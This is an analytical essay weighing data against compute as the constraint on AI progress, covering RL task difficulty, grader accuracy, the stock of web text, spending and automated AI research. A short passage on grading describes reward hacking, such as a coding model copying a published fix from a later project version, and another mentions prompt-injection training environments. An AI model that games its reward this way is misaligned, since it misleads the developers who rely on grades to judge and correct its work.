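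Making more attempts at each task helps less than it would seem from the table, because larger groups mean fewer of them in a batch. A batch of B attempts contains B/G groups. When p is very small, each group has about a G × p chance of being mixed, so the batch yields about B × p useful groups whatever G is. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32 while keeping the total fixed, and the results hardly changed.

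### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

The success rate rises as the model learns, so a useful task eventually becomes too easy. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including both successes and failures. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Interviewees also wanted a smooth range of difficulty, so that once the model has mastered easier tasks, it can start to solve ones it had always failed.

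Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) automated this adjustment in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments, each with a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. When the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the top level, RLVE adds a harder one.

They then took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers had already trained with RL for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until it had almost stopped improving. Further training on its old problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 environments raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute. For that model, the tasks were clearly what limited further improvement. The result may not carry over to a large model that still has plenty to learn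 from its current tasks. The comparison also changed both the variety of the problems and their difficulty.

A separate experiment on a single environment isolated the effect of difficulty. With a fixed range of difficulty, the model either mastered everything and stopped learning, or learned slowly because most problems were too hard. Adjusting the range avoided both problems. But this method needs a program that produces harder problems on demand, which is easy to write for sorting and much harder for most office work.

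### Accurate grading and scarce experts

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. In a coding task, it might find the published fix in a later version of the project. Harder tasks need more accurate graders, because false passes make up a larger share of all passes when real successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. If the model truly succeeds half the time, about 1% of the passes are false. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about half are false, and at 0.1%, about nine in ten are. Training on that last task would mostly reinforce whatever gets failed attempts past the grader.

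A grader can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Unit tests confirm that a program works, but a clumsy fix can pass them as easily as a well-designed one. One lab researcher complained that environments built around buggy copies of websites are useless.

Developers can automate some of the checking. In *Agent-World* (2026), an agent attempts each generated task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This removes impossible tasks, but also many difficult ones. A task the agent solves one time in ten has only an 8% chance of being kept. To get tasks well beyond the checking model's ability, a developer needs another way to confirm that they can be solved, such as having an expert solve them.

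Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, the head of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers. He says human expertise is the main bottleneck. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). Designing these environments takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and such people are rare. He warns that building environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

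One startup founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. The two accounts may reflect different fields, since far more people can use a spreadsheet well than can attack a language model. Both accounts come from companies that sell environments.

### More tasks or more kinds of task

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts in a fixed environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. Adding a medical records system or a warehouse simulator increases coverage more than adding a thousand bugs in one software project, which mainly increases quantity.

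Several studies have found that training on a greater variety of environments improves performance. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments for testing, and scores on these rose as models were trained on more of the others. In *Agent-World*, the average benchmark score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, although gains were smaller after about 500. Some of that gain may come from distillation, because the models first learned from 40,000 examples written by a stronger model.

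*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful. Its more interesting result is that 85 carefully checked environments with 2,575 tasks gave better results on a test of tool use than much larger collections.

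Variety can also make up for a smaller number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four environments. The model trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, and it also solved more coding problems when given ten tries at each.

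Realism in training environments may matter less than expected. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, preserved performance even in a realistic simulation of science experiments. The environments that worked best gave the model a lot of information to keep track of and required long plans. The study covered few environments and describes this evidence as only indicative.

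*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained models to search for answers in invented worlds. The models did about as well in new worlds that shared no facts with the training data, including one ten times larger. They had learned a way of searching that doesn't depend on the facts of one world.

Transfer between very different skills is much less reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. So the best set of tasks depends on the model and the skills the developer wants, and nobody can yet reliably predict which skills will improve together.

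### The case for a jump

Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, has argued that much better environments would bring a sudden improvement in AI. It stands to profit if developers agree. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare current RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model separately for each narrow task. GPT-3, trained on a huge variety of text, could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They expect a similar change in RL once developers train models on thousands of diverse environments.

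One estimate of how much material RL needs starts from DeepSeek-R1, whose RL stage used about 600,000 mathematics problems and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If a person needs five minutes for each problem, that is about six years of continuous work. An RL run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, comparable to a frontier model's pretraining, would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts per task and passes through the tasks stayed the same. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate is around 10,000 years, similar to the human effort behind the video game *GTA V*. Developers might need fewer tasks if they repeat them more often. Khatri and colleagues scaled their mathematics runs by reusing the same set of about 53,000 problems many times.

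To get so many tasks, the company proposes replication training, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification. The grader checks that the copy behaves exactly like the original. This makes good use of the huge supply of existing software. But the company concedes in its post that thorough tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need to copy a program exactly. It also doubts that the method would teach management or planning outside software.

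*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) compares GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The post attributes most of this difference in ability to the training data.

The comparison shows how much coverage matters, but it provides little evidence about the value of improving existing environments. Go is close to a perfect environment by standards other than coverage. The rules identify the winner without error, self-play can generate as many games as training needs, and a learner playing a copy of itself always has an opponent at the right level. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players with this training but learned nothing outside Go. The model recipe also limited it, because its network took board positions as input and couldn't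 have read text.

A third post, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), treats tasks and compute as complements. It estimates that the compute for each hard task will soon cost about $2,400 over the task's lifetime, so a bad task can waste compute worth far more than the task cost to make. This is a good reason to build better tasks, but it doesn't imply that AI will improve faster than before.

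### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt responded to the claim that RL runs so far had used very poor environments and that capabilities would leap once developers got good ones. He argued against expecting such a leap. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. He thought better environments had probably driven a substantial part of recent progress already, and he expected further improvements to sustain the trend rather than push progress above it.

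Greenblatt expects only a modest net gain even if companies had only just started to take the quality of environments seriously, because the extra effort would come out of other work that was nearly as valuable. If models soon become able to build excellent environments for themselves, he expects the effect to arrive gradually, because they will help people build mediocre ones long before they can build excellent ones alone. He counts a fourfold gain in effective compute as only about half a year of progress. By that measure, better environments would have to raise effective compute by considerably more than a factor of 4, and do so quickly, to stand out from the trend.

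Readers raised several objections in the comments. One pointed out that Greenblatt relied heavily on a trend with only about two years of noisy data. The trend comes from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Another noted that Anthropic had taken about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots. If RL took as long to mature, its full benefits would appear in 2026 or 2027. A third expected a sudden leap in computer use once somebody assembled enough gradable tasks, for instance from every game on the online store Steam.

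Progress since then mostly supports Greenblatt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The time horizon therefore doubled roughly every three months, close to the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. More recent models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

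In the later period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the pace from April 2024 to the end of 2025 at about 15 points a year.

Greenblatt's post did underestimate the pace. He extrapolated that models would complete month-long tasks in three years, which implies a doubling about every six months, and METR's horizons have grown about twice as fast. But the faster growth began in 2024, well before any jump that his opponents were predicting. The smooth trend also doesn't show how much environments contributed, because the total could look the same if they improved enormously while gains from pretraining faded.

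### What more RL compute buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the returns to RL compute from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, 100 times more RL compute raised the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more compute while answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The score rose about half as fast with RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart for o3, the next model, was consistent with this estimate. It showed the score rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

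These returns were acceptable while RL was a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds 9% to the total. If it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period when scaling RL brought gains for little extra compute was nearly over. Progress hasn't slowed noticeably since, though this may be partly due to better tasks, better pretraining and longer reasoning. His estimate is also based on a few charts for one kind of problem, some of which have no numbers on the compute axis.

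The returns are poor partly because a model learns so little from each attempt. Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, when the two outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits on average. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty therefore improves the returns, but only up to the one-bit limit.

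Khatri and colleagues measured the returns more carefully, in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They described the pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C by

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run for an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000.

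With B near 2, the value for the best recipe in one comparison, the model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. After that, almost all further gain has to come from raising the ceiling. The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and changing either can raise the ceiling. Permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised it, as did leaving out groups with identical rewards and calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision. In one test, the higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

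These effects overlap, since undoing any one change in the finished recipe hardly affected the ceiling. The base model also mattered, as a much larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the RL compute, not counting the extra compute for its pretraining.

A straight line on a plot against the logarithm of compute, as in Ord's charts, can be the middle of an S-shaped curve like this one. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with mathematics and coding leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. Early results on one set of tasks therefore do little to predict where performance will level off on another.

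### What a perfect set of tasks would add

A perfect set of tasks would avoid wasting compute on groups with identical rewards. If a quarter of groups have mixed rewards now, tasks of ideal difficulty would give at most four times as many useful groups for the same compute. The gain for training as a whole would be smaller because this affects only the RL part. Exact graders would add to the gain by ensuring that the model learns the intended skill. On hard tasks, that could matter more than the number of useful groups.

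The possible gain from coverage is much larger, because the model could practice work that no document records. The size of the gain depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. A few hundred environments would be enough if practice in them teaches general habits of planning and checking, but if most skills need their own tasks, the perfect set would have to cover almost every kind of work. The gains on unseen environments favor the first possibility, and the uneven results of Cheng and colleagues favor the second.

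It is also unclear how far RL can take a model beyond what it could already do. Cheng and colleagues compared success on the first try with success within 1,024 tries. RL usually raised first-try success but lowered success within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics, so the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

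They also examined how the model solved 240 questions. After RL, 12.7% of its answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that RL created new approaches, because if the original model used an approach 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers included it. Their theory shows that making existing strategies more or less common is enough to produce both the gains and the losses.

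Even so, a good sequence of tasks can teach a model to solve problems far beyond its initial ability, because each skill it masters lets it solve slightly harder tasks some of the time. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play this way. The sequence has to start with something the model sometimes gets right. A model that never succeeds needs better pretraining or worked solutions to imitate, which is one reason small reasoning models learn so much from a stronger model's answers.

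Perfect tasks would be a poor way to teach facts. The pass-or-fail grades from a million attempts carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, far less than a short pretraining run can supply. Perfect tasks also wouldn't speed up work whose results take years to appear. A model can attempt a bug fix thousands of times in an afternoon, but training it to run a company for ten years would take either ten years per attempt or a simulation of the economy accurate enough to grade the result. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that much of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run.

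## Whether data or compute is the binding constraint

Data is currently the binding constraint if an extra dollar spent on it would improve a model more than an extra dollar spent on compute. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this directly, because it would require training models with slightly more of each input and knowing what both cost. Outsiders have to rely on estimates of how much text exists, figures for spending and prices, and arguments about what would limit AI research once AI systems do most of it.

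An input can be in limited supply without being the binding constraint. The web may hold too little text for the models of 2030 while the models of 2026 would still gain more from extra compute than from extra data. The binding constraint can also shift from compute to data as compute budgets grow. A developer with plenty of text can use extra compute to train a larger model on more text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that once the text runs out, extra compute mainly goes into repeated passes over the same tokens.

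### How much public text is left

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated in 2024). Villalobos, Ho and colleagues put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

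They then estimated that developers could train on 10% to 40% of the web's deduplicated text without losing much performance, and that training on it several times would have the same effect as having 3 to 5 times as much text. These adjustments leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock after about four years. The paper's median estimate for when this will happen is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

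Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, gives a similar figure of about 300 trillion useful public tokens in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026). He cites no source for it, so it may not be independent of the Epoch AI estimate. To turn it into a date, let r be the number of tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens then has D/r parameters, and the rule C = 6ND becomes

C = 6D²/r

Training a model on 300 trillion tokens of text, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The text could therefore support a run about 54 times as large, which developers would reach in about 2.5 years if training compute grew by a factor of 5 a year. They would run out of text sooner if they used more tokens per parameter, and later if they repeated the text.

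| Tokens per parameter | Passes over the text | Compute at which the text runs out | Years of growth after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | already passed |

Training on five times as many tokens per parameter makes the date a year earlier. Training on the text four times, which works nearly as well as using fresh text, makes it 1.7 years later. The last row assumes 100 times more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule gives, the upper end of what Patel and Han report for frontier models. The largest models are probably well below that. Villalobos and colleagues note that Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model exceeded the rule by a factor of close to 100, but the 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of only about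 10.

A much larger stock of text would delay the date by only a few years. The compute a run needs grows with the square of the text, so ten times as much text would support runs with 100 times the compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, reaching that level takes only 2.9 years longer. The growth rate of compute matters as much as the size of the stock. Kim and colleagues cite growth of 4-fold a year for pretraining compute and only 3% a year for web text. At that rate of compute growth, the 54-fold increase would take 2.9 years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest runs grew only that fast, the increase would take 4.2 years.

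Progress wouldn't stop on that date, since developers have other sources of data, though most are limited or expensive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion text tokens, too few to prevent a shortage. Using private messages and closed social platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half but would seriously compromise privacy. They also calculate that paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words of ordinary text in a year, about two thirds of what Common Crawl holds, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that price, developers can afford to commission expert work in particular fields, but not text on the scale of the web.

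Text written by models is by far the cheapest to produce. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is unclear how much of this text contains anything new for a model to learn. Patel and Han think pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data turned out to be of little use, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* calls data the true limit in the long run, because the web grows roughly linearly and compute grows exponentially. It treats compute as effectively unlimited, since developers can always add chips or train for longer. The argument shows that data will be scarcer than compute, but it doesn't show which gives the larger gain per dollar, because extra chips and longer training both cost money.

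### What budgets show

AI companies spend much less on data than on compute. Depue puts total spending with data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting AI companies' in-house work. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* roughly guessed more than $10 billion. OpenAI alone spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects its training expenses to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

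These figures understate the cost of data, because companies also use their own staff and chips to produce it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, but the companies don't publish the split. Transformer mentions unattributed guesses that generating data takes about 20% of compute. If that held for OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, generating data would have cost $1 billion, about twice as much as the final training runs.

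Forecasts of data spending conflict. Depue expects it to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which means nearly doubling every year. He argues that developers used to have plenty of text and too few chips and are now entering a "data-limited regime". He thinks models do worst in fields that the web covers poorly, and that much of the past year's visible progress came from collecting data for particular skills. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes documents in which OpenAI expected the cost of acquiring training data to fall from $500 million a year to $200 million. The two forecasts may cover different kinds of spending, since a company could pay less to license text while paying far more for experts and RL environments. OpenAI's forecast may also predate the boom in RL environments.

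### Why a small budget share can mislead

Data's small share of the budget does not by itself show that data matters little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how an input's share of spending relates to its effect on output. If a company chooses its inputs to minimize cost, and doubling every input doubles the output, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

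The gain from spending one more dollar on an input is proportional to the input's elasticity divided by current spending on it, so the budget alone can't show which input is binding. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on compute and $2 billion on data. If compute's elasticity is ten times that of data, an extra dollar adds the same amount on either, and neither input is binding. If the elasticities are instead 0.8 for compute and 0.2 for data, an extra dollar adds 2.5 times as much on data as on compute.

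The share is also a poor guide to the elasticity. Most pretraining text comes from the public web and costs little more than collecting and filtering it, yet language models couldn't exist without it. Depue calls the internet a one-time subsidy for this reason. An input may also have a small share because a company can't get more of it. If only a few dozen people can design a certain kind of task, a company will spend little on them however useful they are.

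An input can be cheap and still indispensable. Suppose each unit of training takes $1 of data and $9 of compute, and neither is any use without the other. Data is only 10% of the cost, but losing a tenth of the data would cut output by a tenth, just as losing a tenth of the compute would.

### Compute shortages

Prices are better evidence that compute is scarce. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports an April talk in which Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the price of Nvidia compute time had risen about 48% in recent months even though supply was growing. OpenAI had cut back its video tool Sora to free compute for its main services, and users of Anthropic's coding tool were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

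Such a price rise shows that buyers wanted more compute than sellers could offer at the old price. It also means each dollar buys about a third less compute, so a chip shortage can make it more worthwhile to spend money on data that saves compute.

Galabov's examples mostly concern serving customers, but the same chips can train models, so strong customer demand makes research more expensive too. Within the companies, AI agents also use compute that could go to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 post in which OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

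### China's shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers face limits on both data and compute. US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with about 49% for English and 5% for Japanese. WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, don't share their data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, in fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

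If Chinese also made up 1.3% of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be 6.6 trillion Chinese tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a training run of only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of Grok 4's. Developers training only on Chinese web text would therefore have run out of data years ago.

But Chinese developers also train on text in other languages. Much of what a model learns from English text about mathematics, programming or science is useful in any language, so the shortage mainly affects knowledge of Chinese law, business and culture. The 1.3% figure also reflects where people publish more than how much they write. Japanese has almost four times the share only because so much Chinese writing is inside closed apps. The shortage is therefore partly a problem of access, which a government can change more easily than it can build a chip industry.

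### Would missing data slow automated AI research?

If AI systems take over AI research, research labor could grow much faster than the supply of chips or of data from people, and a shortage of either could then hold back progress. Transformer describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, and Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher.

Davidson thinks data would cause little delay. Optimists expect automation to start with AI research itself, where code is easy to check and the experts already work at the company. The automated researchers would then look for a learning method that needs far less data, which the optimists argue must be possible because people learn from so little. AI systems could then learn law or drug discovery mostly from digital environments, needing only a little human data to confirm that the skills carry over. Davidson also expects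 spending to solve much of the problem, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way."

Reed expects missing data to cause delays from the start, because AI research involves many skills people learn through experience, such as choosing promising ideas, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. AI research also depends on making chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects a developer would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Such delays could add several years to the process. He also thinks automated researchers would be especially weak at inventing new paradigms, the step Davidson relies on.

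The crux is whether AI systems can find a much more efficient learning method with the skills they can learn from today's data. If the search mostly takes coding and quick experiments, they can start without the missing data. If it takes judgment that researchers build up over years, they would need the missing data before they could find a method that works without it. Human learning shows that an efficient method exists, but not that it is easy to find. Reed's TSMC example is a stronger objection to a rapid expansion of chip production than to Davidson's first stage, which could run on existing chips.

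A related argument is that data on projects lasting months is slow to collect. Published papers and programs leave out most of the failed experiments, abandoned drafts and discussions behind them. If a model has to train on whole projects to learn how to run one, developers will need to record projects as they happen. They can record many at once, but a six-month project will still take six months to record.

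So far, models don't seem to need training examples as long as the tasks they complete. METR's time horizon rose from under four hours to about 12 hours in six months, which is hard to explain if developers first had to collect huge numbers of day-long recordings. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic graders, and most six-month projects have neither. AI companies can also supply records of long projects in their own field unusually easily, because their code histories, experiment logs and internal messages already document much of the work.

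Improving the data may be among the easiest parts of AI research to automate. According to Patel and Han, Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that an automated researcher could find many of the past improvements to pretraining data by trial and error, training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results. These experiments can be small and take little compute. DCLM's smallest runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP each, so 10^25 FLOP, 2% of Grok 4's compute, would be enough for 500,000 of them, or for fewer than 900 runs at DCLM's largest scale. Automated testing would therefore be fast as long as small runs predict the results of large ones. They did so well for DCLM's filters but may not for every change.

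Anson Ho takes a similar view of the role of compute in an Epoch AI post on software progress. Many new algorithms help only at large scale, and Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Automated researchers would therefore need a lot of compute to tell which ones work. Ho notes that this bottleneck may be weaker for data, and that better RL environments alone could perhaps keep AI progress accelerating. He still expects compute to be a strong constraint, and gives only about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

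### Can research labor replace experiment compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They assume that labor L and research compute K combine into research effort F as follows:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute stays fixed, more labor keeps adding to research effort when σ is above 1 (labor and compute are substitutes), but research effort hits a ceiling when σ is below 1 (they are complements). The table shows the research effort from 100 times as much labor and the same compute, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

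| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | almost none |

To estimate σ, the researchers looked at how companies responded to prices. A company that minimizes its costs will choose compute and labor so that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to labor over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

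Their other specification measures research compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

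We can't tell from the data which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second specification, this puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the nearly perfect fit (R² = 0.98). The estimate depends almost entirely on how headcount changed. The first specification has a different problem, which is that companies may have bought more compute to train larger models, not to replace researchers.

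Denain and Wu's later estimate also casts some doubt on the ratio of a third. If only $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion went into final training runs, the company spent nine times as much on other research compute as on those runs. An error in the ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

Most of the paper's robustness checks gave similar results. The important exception was a different way of calculating compute prices, which lowered the first specification's σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

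Neither specification includes data. Cunningham and colleagues add it to their model as a separate input to AI capabilities, but find almost no public figures on what companies spend on it. Their tentative calculation, which has no separate term for data, suggests that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%, less than the roughly 15% needed for such acceleration in their model.

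### The answer by domain

For ordinary English web text, compute is probably still the binding constraint on the largest training runs. A frontier run near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't yet use all the good text, so more text of the same kind would add little. A project that hasn't filtered its text well should do that first, since careful filtering takes a small part of a training budget. Data is already the tighter constraint for languages and specialist fields, such as medicine, that have little text online.

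In mathematics and programming, a developer can turn compute into data. A model can write many problems and attempt them, and the developer keeps those whose answers pass a check. Compute therefore limits most of this work, both generating the problems and training on them. Hard tasks are the exception. Depue says developers are quickly running out of them for RL, and they are also the hardest for a model to write and check.

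Long office work is the clearest case for data as the binding constraint. SemiAnalysis describes GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, many of which take a person several hours. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks. If such experts charge $100 an hour and need ten hours to write and check a task, a thousand training tasks for each of the 44 occupations would cost $44 million, about 0.2% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. A first collection is therefore affordable. The harder problems are finding suitable experts, grading work that has no single right answer, and getting access to how companies really operate.

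Depue claims that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if they had as much training data. Nobody has tested this, and programming also has the advantage that a computer can check much of the work. His argument about rare cases is stronger. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small dataset that covers the steps where the model usually fails can therefore be far more useful than its size suggests. But the companies that own such data may refuse to sell it. One reader of his essay objected that they would be giving away their advantage, and proposed models that learn on the job from private data without passing anything back to the developer.

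In the physical world, data is the binding constraint wherever a model has to learn from the results of its actions. Some sciences have plenty of raw measurements; Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of genomic data a year by 2025. But a DNA sequence doesn't show what happens to a patient after a treatment, and a video of a factory doesn't record how hard a worker tightened a bolt. Building a simulation accurate enough to replace real trials requires the same missing data. Depue expects automation of physical work to run about three years behind automation of office work. That could be enough time to collect data for a robot that handles objects, but it isn't enough to finish a drug trial that follows patients for five years.
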